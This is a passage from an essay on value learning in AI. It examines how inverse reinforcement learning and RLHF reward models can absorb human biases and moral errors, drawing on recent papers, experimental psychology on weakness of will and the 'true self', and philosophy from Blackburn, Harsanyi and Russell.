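The near-optimal method needs no labels, but if the reward stands for what is right, the method has to assume that people nearly always do right. It starts from a planner that always acts optimally and infers from Ruth's conduct that returning a wallet is worth 60 minutes for a local and 15 for a foreigner. These rewards already explain how far she walks, so moving her prejudice into the planner during the later adjustment would not improve the fit. If a slaveholder ran his estate efficiently, the method would infer a reward on which slavery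 was close to right.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give a precise version of the assumption. Their method takes several imperfect people and requires the researcher to declare a limit ε for each one on how far she falls short of the best possible conduct. A candidate reward r survives only if, for every person k,

V*(r) − V_k(r) ≤ ε_k

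Here V*(r) is the most reward anyone could get under r, and V_k(r) is the reward person k's conduct gets. They contrast this with methods that estimate each person's expertise or noise, including Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025). They object that fitting such models tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

In one experiment, simulated people crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each person knew how to use only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best conduct fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one person and 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum entropy method on the same data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. So a group's behavior can reveal more than any member knows, as long as the members are ignorant of different things. The same might be true of moral blind spots if one person neglects foreigners and another neglects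 animals.

But the guarantee holds only if the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. In a town where everyone treats foreigners very badly, a strict limit rules out the right reward, and a limit loose enough to allow it also allows many wrong ones. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring the method's performance. For a moral reward, this monitoring would again require some cases where the right answer is known.

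Sometimes a few such cases are enough. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns from people of unknown skill. It assumes that everyone's actions are a mixture of the same good conduct and the same bad conduct, in different proportions. The differences between people let the program sort the actions into two kinds but don't show which kind is good, so it sometimes labels the good actions as bad and the bad ones as good. An expert therefore checks a few actions, and if most of the checked labels are wrong, the program swaps all the labels. Pan and colleagues used five checks, though a single one worked about as well.

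They tested this on simulated robots, with six demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. The program classified at least 99.9 per cent of the actions correctly in its first stage. When the shares ranged only from 5 to 15 per cent, the demonstrators were harder to tell apart. In one environment, 57 per cent of the actions the program first labelled good were bad, although further training reduced this to about 8 per cent.

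In the town where ninety people keep the wallets they find and ten return them, such a program could learn from a single moral label that returning them is the good conduct, instead of taking the majority's behavior as right. One label could be enough because the model allows for only one kind of good conduct and one kind of bad. If some of the keepers were greedy, others hated foreigners and others were forgetful, one label might not be enough to tell them apart.

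## Asking a judge which choices are biased

In Pan and colleagues' method, an expert checks about five actions and the program does the rest. A language model can check far more, so a researcher could have one estimate whether each human choice was a lapse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (May 2026), by Tiffany Horter and three colleagues, does this for choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The program lowers β for each choice that the language model, acting as judge, rates as biased. The resulting reward therefore depends on what the judge counts as a bias.

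### From comparisons to a chatbot

In RLHF, developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This second stage doesn't use the original choices, so any mistake the reward model learned from them carries over to the chatbot.

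The reward model learns by the Boltzmann rule for two options. If r is the number it gives an answer, each comparison contributes a loss of

loss = −ln σ(β·(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The loss is small if the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one, and large if it scores below. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss as small as possible.

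Instead of using one fixed β, Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own:

β = σ(k·(θ − D))

D is the judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. On the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with a D of 0.2 then gets a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002, so β is close to either 1 or 0 unless D is near θ.

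The estimate concerns the answer the person chose as well as the question. In a famous problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Most think it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A correct answer should keep its full weight, even though the question misleads most people. When Horter and colleagues let β depend on the question alone, the trained model gave the correct answer about 9 per cent of the time, no better than with a fixed β. When β depended on the chosen answer, the model was right about 55 per cent of the time.

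### Three wrong labels for every right one

The smaller of the two datasets, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, the correct one and the one the bias would suggest. They simulated a biased public by giving each question three labels that preferred the biased answer and one that preferred the correct answer, instead of collecting new choices from people.

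For BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which rated the biased answer as the more biased of the two in 98 per cent of cases. For CogBias, it was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, which did so in 82.2 per cent of cases after a correction. On some types of bias, this judge tended to rate the wrong answer as more biased, so the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each type to identify those types and reversed its ratings on them.

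They then trained another version of Mistral-7B on the CogBias labels and tested it on new questions. Before training, it chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. The table shows its accuracy after training on different mixtures of labels.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
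| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one in the training labels, the model with a fixed β learned the majority's mistakes almost perfectly, but with the judge's β it became more accurate than it had been before training. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent. On BRU, the judge's β gave 49.2 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a fixed β. The judge's β score was also 8.3 points above the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions that gain was not statistically significant.

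The method helped more when the judge was better at recognising the bias. It gained more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β on each of the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time. It gained at most one point on the four types where the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

### What a lower β can do

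A single question shows how a minority of labels can win. Let x be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. With one correct label and three biased ones, the total loss is

L(x) = −ln σ(β_c·x) − 3·ln σ(−β_b·x)

where β_c belongs to the correct label and β_b to each biased label. This curve is shaped like a bowl, and its slope at x = 0 is (3β_b − β_c)/2. Its lowest point is therefore at a positive x, where the correct answer has the higher reward, only if the slope at zero is negative. That requires

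β_c > 3·β_b

So the correct label's β has to be more than three times the biased label's. With five biased labels it would have to be more than five times as large, which may be part of the reason why accuracy falls in the last row of the table. If β is 1 throughout, the three-to-one majority wins and x settles at −ln(3), or about −1.1. If the judge gives the correct choice a D of 0.3 and the biased choice a D of 0.5, the two values of β are 0.953 and 0.047, and x settles at about 2.6. (A real reward model learns from thousands of questions at once, so this describes the pull of the labels and not the exact result.)

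The judge can rank the two choices correctly and still fail to change the outcome. If it gives the correct choice a D of 0.1 and the biased choice a D of 0.3, both are below the threshold θ, so both labels keep a β above 0.95 and the majority wins. With values of 0.35 and 0.45, which are closer together but on opposite sides of the threshold, the ratio of the two βs is about 4.5 and the minority wins. The outcome therefore depends heavily on θ. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by testing combinations on a separate set of questions and keeping the one that best distinguished correct preferences from biased ones. They could do this only because they knew the correct answers.

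A low β gives a label little weight, but the formula never makes β negative, so a label for the biased answer never counts as evidence for the correct one. The labels of Shejole and colleagues' "adversarial" workers, by contrast, could count that way. If all four labels prefer the biased answer, any β above zero still favours that answer. The method therefore works only if at least one person chose correctly, which was always the case in these experiments.

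To test how the method copes with a worse judge, Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's ratings until its accuracy fell to 57 per cent. The gap between the two βs was still 1.12 times as large on average where the judge was right as where it was wrong, and they conclude that the method is relatively insensitive to the judge's mistakes. But they recalculated the weights without training a new model with them. This slight advantage is also much smaller than the threefold difference that the minority needs. The near-zero gains on the four types of bias that the judge couldn't recognise seem a better guide to how the method copes with a poor judge.

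### The bias they left out

Horter and colleagues used 29 of the 30 biases in CogBias. They excluded stereotyping because they regard it as a "social bias rather than a cognitive bias", although CogBias lists it with the others. The method did not require this exclusion. The formula for β accepts any estimate between 0 and 1, so the researchers themselves had to draw the line between faulty thinking and faulty values.

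They drew the line there because they assume that people have true preferences which a bias can obscure, and they want to recover what a person would have chosen without it. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism, but they answer that they do so only where a long history of psychological experiments has shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, because most people who come to see the point about bank tellers would want to take their answer back. But someone who prefers not to work with foreigners might still have that preference after thinking it over.

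Stereotyping can be either an execution error or a moral error, though. One manager makes an execution error when he rejects a young woman because he greatly overestimates how many young women leave within a year. His mistake is much like the base rate fallacy, which is one of the eight biases in BRU. Another manager makes a moral error when he rejects her because he doesn't want women in the office. Both managers prefer the same answer, so leaving stereotyping off the list of biases puts the first manager's mistake into the reward along with the second manager's values, while including it would have treated both as faulty thinking.

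Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot which of two applicants to accept, and the one with better references has a foreign name. Three out of four people dislike foreigners and so prefer the answer that recommends the other applicant. A judge that looks for anchoring or sunk costs finds neither and gives both answers a D of 0.1, so all four labels keep their weight and the reward model learns to favour discrimination. If the judge is told to look for prejudice, it might give the discriminating choice a D of 0.9. That choice's β is then practically zero, and the reward model learns from the one remaining label to favour the fair answer.

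In the second case the rationality parameter has absorbed a moral error, even though the labels and the formula are the same. The difference comes from the instructions and from what the judge counts as prejudice, so each D is a normative assumption about a single choice. A judge told to look for cruelty would work the same way, but so would one told to look for sentimentality. That judge could remove the influence of the one person in four who thinks the landlord should give a struggling tenant another month to pay, and the reward model would then learn harshness as easily as it learned fairness.

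The researchers would also need a different standard for checking the judge. To correct its ratings and choose the threshold, they have to mark which answers are right. Probability theory determines the right answer to the Linda problem, but for prejudice they would have to rely on their own moral views. Psychological experiments couldn't replace those views, because an experiment can show that people discriminate, and perhaps why, but not that discrimination is wrong. And if everyone in a town preferred the discriminating answer, even a perfect judge would have no correct label to keep.

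### Weakness of will in the eye of the beholder

A language model learns from human writing what people call a bias or a lapse. Horter and colleagues expect the training text to already contain what a model needs to recognise bias. How people distinguish a lapse from a value therefore matters. On the traditional view, the distinction depends only on whether the person acted against her own judgement or intention. If people also consider whether they approve of what she did, then their moral views are part of the distinction.

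May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, tested this with short stories. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character displayed weakness of will. In the first experiment, with 97 participants, the average was 5.57 for a dieter who ate donuts against both his judgement and his resolution, and 3.08 for a woman who began an affair without going against either. Two characters who each went against only one averaged about 4.2. A second experiment, with 274 participants and stories about skydiving, found a similar pattern, with ratings about a point lower. May and Holton suspected this was because nobody has strong moral feelings about skydiving.

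They tested this suspicion on 117 students, each of whom read one of four stories about Phil. In two, Phil has joined a French class and resolves to stay at home and read the set texts. In the other two, he has joined a neo-Nazi group and resolves to stay at home and read its texts. In every story, his friends call and he gives in and goes out with them, though he thinks it would be better to stay in. They either have pizza and watch a film, or drink too many beers and pick fights with immigrant children.

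| Phil had resolved to read | Pizza and a film | Drinking and fights |
|---|---|---|
| French texts | 5.23 | 5.73 |
| Nazi texts | 4.89 | 5.52 |

Participants rated Phil about half a point more weak-willed when he went out to pick fights. The effect only just reached statistical significance (F(1,113) = 4.10, p = 0.045) and was small, with a partial η² of about 0.035. Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors in the design are set aside. Whether the resolution he broke was innocent or vile made no significant difference. Most participants thought Phil weak-willed even when the resolution he broke was to study Nazism.

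Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) report a far larger effect in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, which repeated an experiment by Sousa and Mauro, this time with 139 participants. In one story, a professional assassin decides it would be best to quit, but the next day the money sways him and he kills again. In another, he decides it would be best to carry on, but a feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for a peaceful job. Some participants read similar stories about a robber. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average rating for weakness of will was 5.73 when the character did the wrong thing and 2.74 when he did the right thing, a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, even though participants in both groups tended to agree that he had gone against his own decision.

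The effect may be larger here because the assassin abandons his plan out of conscience, whereas Phil abandons his Nazi texts for a pizza, which doesn't reflect well on him. Readers might also doubt that a man who felt this way had really concluded that killing was best, although the story says he was completely sure. His case resembles that of Victor, whose last-minute pity for his brother could count as a temptation in Evans and colleagues' model, though most of these participants would probably side with the pity.

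Another experiment in the same paper tested judgements about values directly, using two versions of a story about a man named Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to an urge to discriminate. In the other, he believes he should favour his own race but sometimes gives in to an urge to treat people equally. In both, he wishes he could get rid of the urge. The 54 participants rated whether Jim "actually values" what he has the urge to do, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 when the urge was to treat people equally and 6.63 when it was to discriminate, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations.

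Participants in both groups gave nearly the same ratings for what Jim believed and what he felt, but the groups differed on what counted as a value and what counted as a lapse. A reward function based on their judgements would come closer to favouring equality for both Jims, including the one who is ashamed of his fairness.

### A self that is good deep down

These results might have a common explanation. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) propose that people believe everyone has a "true self" which draws them towards the good. People with this belief would see good urges as part of who someone really is and bad urges as interference. In the first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better or for the worse, and said whether each change came from the person's true self. In the second, 201 participants judged changes that liberals or conservatives would welcome, such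 as becoming more concerned about global warming or more patriotic. In both studies, participants tended to attribute a change to the true self more when they thought it was good. The effect was very large in the first study (partial η² of 0.39) and small in the second (0.04).

Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* and registered their plan in advance. Each participant judged four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad and 1.46 of the neutral. The effect was about half as large as in the original (0.20), but the political effect was much larger (0.35). The next table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 9, of how much a political change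 came from the true self.

| Participants | Changes that liberals favour | Changes that conservatives favour |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The belief in a good true self has limits, since participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self. When someone began to treat ethnic minorities better, 66 per cent attributed the change to the true self, compared with 56 per cent when someone began to treat them worse. The pattern was reversed in a story about a boss, where 44 per cent attributed the change for the better to the true self and 59 per cent attributed the change for the worse to it. A judge with this tendency would discount wrongdoing somewhat more often than good conduct, but would still count much wrongdoing as what people really value.

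Researchers disagree about why people believe the true self is good. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* records Gloria Origgi's suggestion that the belief protects our reputation, and Ophelia Deroy's that it reflects the same optimism that makes us overrate our own abilities. The reply there is that people also see a good true self in others, where they have no reputation of their own to protect. Lee and Feldman's results partly support both sides. Participants rated their own true selves as better than the average person's, but they rated both as good (82.8 and 71.8 on a scale from 0 to 100).

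Lee and Feldman also mention psychological essentialism, a general habit of explaining things by a hidden inner nature. This could explain why people believe in a true self, but not why they think it is good. A reviewer makes a similar point in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter #372*. Lee and Feldman had cited a 2019 paper by the reviewer in support, and the reviewer objects that it did not examine beliefs about morality.

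There is also doubt about how much the true self explains these judgements. To test whether it causes them, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe told 570 participants beforehand that the character was either fundamentally good or fundamentally evil. If the explanation is right, a fundamentally evil man who fails to carry out a murder should seem more weak-willed, because he has gone against his true self. The overall effect was in the predicted direction and statistically significant (p = 0.003). But the differences were only 0.16 standard deviations for weakness of will and 0.10 for valuing, compared with 1.7 and 1.1 in the earlier experiments. Newman and his colleagues suggest that participants may have continued to believe in some hidden good even in a man the story called evil. Moral approval may instead affect these judgements mostly in some other way. *Non-psychological weakness of will*, by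 Doucet and Turri, reports five experiments on influences beyond the commitments a person breaks, including stereotypes and the consequences of the act.

Participants might also be reasoning sensibly from what most people are like. If nearly everyone thinks killing is wrong, an assassin with qualms probably thinks so too, whatever he has told himself. The same assumption made the bag thief look like a good person with poor self-control, and in some cases it may be true. But to reach their different verdicts, liberals and conservatives would need quite different ideas of what most people are like. Perhaps each side overestimates how many people agree with it. Lee and Feldman found that participants saw more of the true self in changes that fitted social norms, but the correlations for their main ratings were weak, between 0.09 and 0.21.

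### What a system would inherit

None of these experiments tested a language model, so it is uncertain how far a judge like Mistral shares the human tendency. If it does, even a slight tendency could matter, because Horter and colleagues' formula magnifies small differences near the threshold. Suppose the Jim who believes in discrimination prefers the discriminating answer three times out of four, and the fair answer once, when sympathy overrides his belief. A judge that gave the discriminating choices a D of 0.45 and the fair one a D of 0.35 would be only slightly readier to see the discriminating choices as lapses. With those values, however, the one fair label would outweigh the other three, and the learned reward would favour equality.

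If the reward is meant to describe Jim, this is probably a mistake, since on reflection he wishes he could discriminate more consistently. If it is meant to represent what is right, the result is welcome, but the system learned it from the judge, not from Jim. A judge who shared Jim's beliefs would rate his sympathy as the lapse. That judge would also rate the other Jim's belief in equality as a lapse, if that Jim gave in to his urge often enough to leave some discriminating choices on record.

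Two judges can also disagree about a person when neither is obviously confused about his psychology. In a third study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe, some participants read about a man who desires other men but believes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Others read about a man who feels distaste for homosexuality but believes on reflection that it is acceptable. Liberals tended to see the accepting belief, but not the condemning one, as part of the man's true self, and conservatives did the opposite. A system that took its ratings from liberals would count the first man's desire as his value and his disapproval as interference, while one that took them from conservatives would learn the reverse from the same choices. Either system would store the disagreement as differences in β, and anyone who inspected it would see only that it had rated some of the man's choices as less rational than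 others.

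## The contented sadist: why a model of what people value has no place for wrong values

Jim and the others in those experiments are all torn, so a judge can count something in each of them as a lapse. Edmund enjoys other people's pain and feels no conflict about it. He works out what will hurt his neighbour most, does it at the right moment and has no regrets afterwards. He knows exactly how the neighbour feels, and that is what he enjoys. He would do the same after a month of reflection, and he has never wished to be different.

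Edmund's sadism doesn't come from temptation, false belief or poor planning. A model with an unrestricted bias term could still describe him as a saint whose planning always fails, but that description would be false. It is harder to say whether a model that describes him correctly can also represent his values as wrong.

### Nothing to regret

Suppose an evening spent tormenting the neighbour is worth 10 to Edmund and an evening with a book is worth 4. He torments the neighbour, so his regret (the best available reward minus the reward he gets) is 10 − 10 = 0. If he had read the book instead, his regret would have been 6, and reading would have counted as the mistake under the model.

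The argument that the model has no place for his moral error goes as follows:

1. With a descriptive target, the true reward is whatever the person values. Edmund's true reward therefore gives 10 to cruelty.
2. An error in his conduct is a shortfall measured by that reward, which means regret above zero.
3. His regret is zero, so the noise and bias terms have no error to absorb.
4. An error in the learner's estimate is a difference between the inferred reward and the true one. A learner that infers 10 for cruelty has made no such error.
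5. The model contains a reward, a planner and a policy, and none of them stands for what is right.

So "this reward is mistaken" can only mean that the learner has inferred Edmund's values incorrectly. Similarly, a census of religion can be wrong about what people believe, but it doesn't record whether their beliefs are true. A researcher could choose another reward that values cruelty at −20, and by that measure Edmund's regret would be 24. But the researcher would be supplying that standard, since nothing about Edmund makes it the correct one.

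This problem would remain even if someone resolved the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. A researcher could have unlimited data, a perfect model of Edmund's biases and complete certainty about his reward, and still have no answer to the moral question of whether Edmund's values are wrong.

### Values that rest on a mistake

Many people who do cruel things are not like Edmund. Take a father who beats his son because he believes that beatings make boys honest, and who dislikes doing it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* has a formula that separates the two men. The value of an outcome o to a person is

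V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what o is worth to him in itself. Impact(o, x) is the difference he expects o to make to the chance of another outcome x, weighted by how much he cares about x. Suppose a beating is worth −1 to the father in itself, and an honest son is worth 10 more than a dishonest one. He thinks the chance of honesty is 80 per cent with beatings and 50 per cent without, so the impact is 3 and the total is 2. If beatings in fact make no difference, the true impact is 0 and the total is −1. He has then been making a mistake by his own values, which a descriptive model can represent.

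An ordinary utility function keeps only the totals, and the paper objects that these can't show whether someone values one thing for the sake of another. A mild sadist for whom a beating is worth 2 in itself would look just like the father. A learner that also records whether people value a thing for itself or for the sake of something else can therefore correct more wrongs, possibly many more. People have often justified cruelty by what they thought would happen without it, as when they burned witches because they feared witchcraft.

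But Edmund's 10 comes entirely from r(o), which contains no probability to correct. The paper takes values to be "psychological facts" and assumes that the AI system's goal is to maximise its estimate of them, so the target is a description of what people value. The paper is mainly about how a system could predict values that a person has never had occasion to show. Its example is that Emmanuel Macron's cousin surely doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, which anyone can infer from his likely interest in staying healthy. The same reasoning would correctly predict which new inventions Edmund would enjoy using on his neighbour.

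People also disown some of their values. If Edmund wished that he didn't enjoy cruelty, that wish would be among his values too, and a model could treat his cruelty as a lapse. But people can disown good impulses as well as bad ones, like the version of Jim who is ashamed of his fairness. Some philosophers define a person's good as what he would want for himself if he were fully informed and rational, but even they can't guarantee that a fully informed and rational Edmund would be kind.

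### Wanting to do whatever is right

In Evans and colleagues' model, an agent can be wrong about whether a shop is open. A modeller could add beliefs about right and wrong in the same way, and so represent some people's moral errors as false beliefs. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, uses an example from the philosopher Jamie Dreier in which Kalista desires to do what is right. On the *de re* reading, Kalista wants to do each thing that is in fact right, such as visiting a sick friend. On the *de dicto* reading, she has a single general desire to do whatever is right, which she could have without knowing what that is. Carbonell points out that if she has this general desire and thinks that beating up homeless people is right, she will want to beat them up.

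Suppose Kalista gets 1 from doing the right thing and 0 from doing the wrong thing, and let m stand for the moral facts. She is 90 per cent sure that m makes the beating right, and gives the other 10 per cent to m making it right to leave people alone. She therefore expects 0.9 from the beating and 0.1 from leaving them alone. If she chooses the beating and it is wrong, she gets 0 when she could have had 1. Her regret is 1 by her own standard, so the model can now represent her as morally mistaken.

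It can do so only because it has the extra variable. Kalista's conduct is evidence about what she believes about m, but it doesn't show what m is. When the question was whether Beth knew the Noodle Shop had closed, the researcher could find out whether it had. Here the researcher has to supply the moral answer, or some evidence for it. Kalista's desire to do what is right is a fact about her, but what would satisfy it depends on what is right, so the target is no longer purely descriptive.

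The usefulness of this approach also depends on how many people resemble Kalista. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people don't. He was attacking externalism, the view that someone can judge an act to be right and, without being irrational, feel no motivation to do it. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the argument with a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend persuades her that she ought to vote for the social democrats, and she becomes motivated to do so. Smith thinks a good person's motives reliably follow her judgement in this way, and he asks how an externalist could explain it. Her old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the change. A standing desire to do whatever is right could, but then she would care about honesty, justice and her own children only because caring about them is right, which Smith calls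 "a fetish or moral vice".

He compares it to Bernard Williams's case of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says that if the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many".

Lillehammer answers with cases in which the general desire leads people to act well. A woman who is tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she judges that an affair would be wrong, and her desire to do what is right keeps her from having one. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and goes to the police because he thinks it is right, knowing that the boy will be executed. It would be strange to demand that a good father want, for its own sake, to send his son to his death.

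Carbonell argues that the two kinds of motive can work together. Williams's man could care enough about his wife to save her without any principle, and still check that he was allowed to. If the only way to reach her were to drive his boat through twenty swimming children, even his wife might want him to check. Bosco (2025) also disputes that the fetishism charge defeats externalism. Some defenders of Smith reply that the general desire is a fetish even when it is only one motive among several.

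Lillehammer's cases seem enough to show that decent people sometimes act on the general desire to do what is right, but a model of their errors also has to account for how strong that desire is. Suppose Edmund puts some value, w, on acting rightly, but believes there is nothing wrong with tormenting his neighbour. Once he learns that it is wrong, the cruel evening is worth 10 and the evening with a book is worth 4 + w. If w is more than 6, he will stop, and his earlier cruelty was a mistake by his own standards. If w is 2, he will carry on, knowing that he is doing wrong, with a regret of zero. In the original example, Edmund's w is zero. If Smith is right about good people, their w is low too, so correcting false moral beliefs in this way would correct little of what anyone does.

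### Moral mistakes without moral facts

Including a variable for the moral facts may seem to require that such facts exist. Anti-realists deny that they do, but they also say that people make moral mistakes. If they can explain these mistakes in purely psychological terms, perhaps a descriptive model could use their explanation.

Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is the best-developed attempt. He holds that moral judgements express attitudes somewhat like desires, but that people can still earn the right to speak of moral truth and error. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) quotes Blackburn's account of how he can doubt his own opinions. Blackburn admires "information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination, coherence". He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these things, and he thinks it would be smug to suppose that he never lacks them himself. So when he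 worries that one of his moral opinions is mistaken, he is worrying that he would give it up if he improved in these ways.

A modeller could adapt this by counting a value as mistaken if the person would abandon it after changes he regards as improvements. What he regards as an improvement is a psychological fact, so the model needs no variable for what is right. This test also covers more than mistakes caused by false factual beliefs, since greater imagination might change the values of someone who already knew all the facts. But it doesn't count Edmund's sadism as mistaken. He admires ingenuity and composure, and he thinks sensitivity is a weakness except where it shows him what will hurt, so no change he would welcome would make him kinder.

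Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, bases an objection to Blackburn on stable beliefs. A person's belief is stable if she would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement. An onlooker can think that Edmund's approval of cruelty is stable but wrong, because she doesn't have to share his idea of improvement. But if her own belief is stable, Blackburn's account seems to leave no way for her to worry that it is wrong. Egan concludes that quasi-realism lets each person infer that she can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can.

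Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan confuses changes that are improvements with changes the believer would regard as improvements. A stable belief survives every change the believer would approve of, but it might not survive a real improvement, so it can be mistaken. Ridge thinks this reply is sound but incomplete, because Blackburn never says precisely what someone is thinking when she thinks she might be fundamentally mistaken. Ridge gives his own account of that thought and argues that Egan conflates what *could* lead her to change her mind with what *would*.

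Ridge also points out that Egan's definition is ambiguous when the changes come in a series, which would matter to anyone trying to program it. Suppose Edmund starts reading novels to learn how to hurt people more cleverly. The novels make him a little more sensitive, he comes to admire sensitivity and cultivates it, and eventually he gives up cruelty. His cruelty counts as stable if we judge the changes by the standards he started with, since the later steps made him worse by those standards, but as unstable if we judge each change by the standards he had at the time, since each was then an improvement. Ridge prefers the second reading, which makes this Edmund's cruelty an error by his own standards. But that reading would also make kindness an error in a kind man who joined the army to protect people, gradually came to admire ruthlessness, and hardened through similar steps.

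Blackburn's reply may successfully defend quasi-realism, but it doesn't help a descriptive model. It relies on the idea of a genuine improvement in someone's values, and on Blackburn's view, calling a change an improvement expresses the speaker's own attitude. Someone other than Edmund has to take that attitude towards his values, so the modeller needs an extra input whether or not there are moral facts. A system that judged everything by its user's values would also give the user the immunity that Egan objects to, since it could find fundamental errors in other people's values but never in the user's.

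### Leaving malice out

A system that learned both Edmund's and his neighbour's values and added them together might protect the neighbour without judging Edmund, but that depends on how strongly each man values the outcomes. Suppose the neighbour assigns −5 to being tormented and 0 to Edmund spending the evening with a book. The cruel evening then totals 10 − 5 = 5 and the quiet one totals 4, so the system would choose the cruel evening.

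John Harsanyi addresses this problem in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), which defends a form of utilitarianism based on preferences. He first corrects for mistakes by counting only a person's true preferences, which are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in a fit state to choose rationally. He then excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Excluding Edmund's pleasure in cruelty gives the cruel evening a total of −5, so the system decides in the neighbour's favour.

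Harsanyi has to exclude sadistic preferences separately because Edmund's survive the correction for ignorance and bad reasoning. The exclusion is an extra moral premise about which satisfactions deserve help. This premise is very plausible, but a better model of Edmund's biases wouldn't supply it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell faces the same problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn mainly from what people do. He answers the worry that they would learn to behave badly with the example of a corrupt official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. A machine that watched the official would learn that he wants his children to be educated, not that it should take bribes itself, and it could look for a harmless way to help. This answer works because the bribes are only a means, like the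 father's beatings. Russell accepts that people who actively want others to suffer may need different treatment, and he turns to Harsanyi's argument to deal with them.

He also shows that malice has the same mathematical form as envy and pride. Let w_A be Alice's own well-being and w_B be Bob's. If Alice is malicious, her utility might be

w_A − c·w_B

If she is merely competitive, she cares about her own well-being and about being ahead of Bob:

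w_A + k·(w_A − w_B) = (1 + k)·w_A − k·w_B

When k is 1, this is 2·w_A − w_B, which ranks all outcomes exactly as the malicious utility does when c is 0.5, so we can't tell from her choices among those outcomes which Alice she is. A filter that removed every wish for someone else to have less would also remove her pleasure in winning a race. Whether to keep that pleasure and how much envy to allow are moral questions.

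A modeller can also filter out malice without saying so, by leaving it off the program's list of possible rewards. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want software agents to reach agreements on people's behalf, which requires a model of what each person cares about. Their method first learns from experts how far an option promotes each value, as people in a given society understand that value. It then learns from a person's choices how much weight she gives each one.

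In the running example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway.

The weights can't be negative. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that they do not consider agents who "prefer to demote certain values", so a driver can at worst be indifferent to sustainability. Suppose a driver likes wasting fuel and takes a third road that scores −2.4 on efficiency and −3.0 on sustainability. With weights of 1 for efficiency and −1 for sustainability, this would be his best choice. But the road is worse than the city route on both values, so no weights that the model allows would put it first. At best, the model could describe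 him as a driver who doesn't care about fuel and has chosen badly. It would likewise describe Edmund as indifferent to kindness and oddly bad at getting what he wants. Part of his moral error would be treated as an execution error because the model's designers ruled out malice in advance.

The method therefore treats as the truth both each person's own weights and the meanings that her society agrees to give the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness might mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal share of the work in another. If a society agreed that fairness meant giving each caste its customary share, the program would learn that definition, and it has no variable for whether the society is right.

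### The case for leaving ethics out

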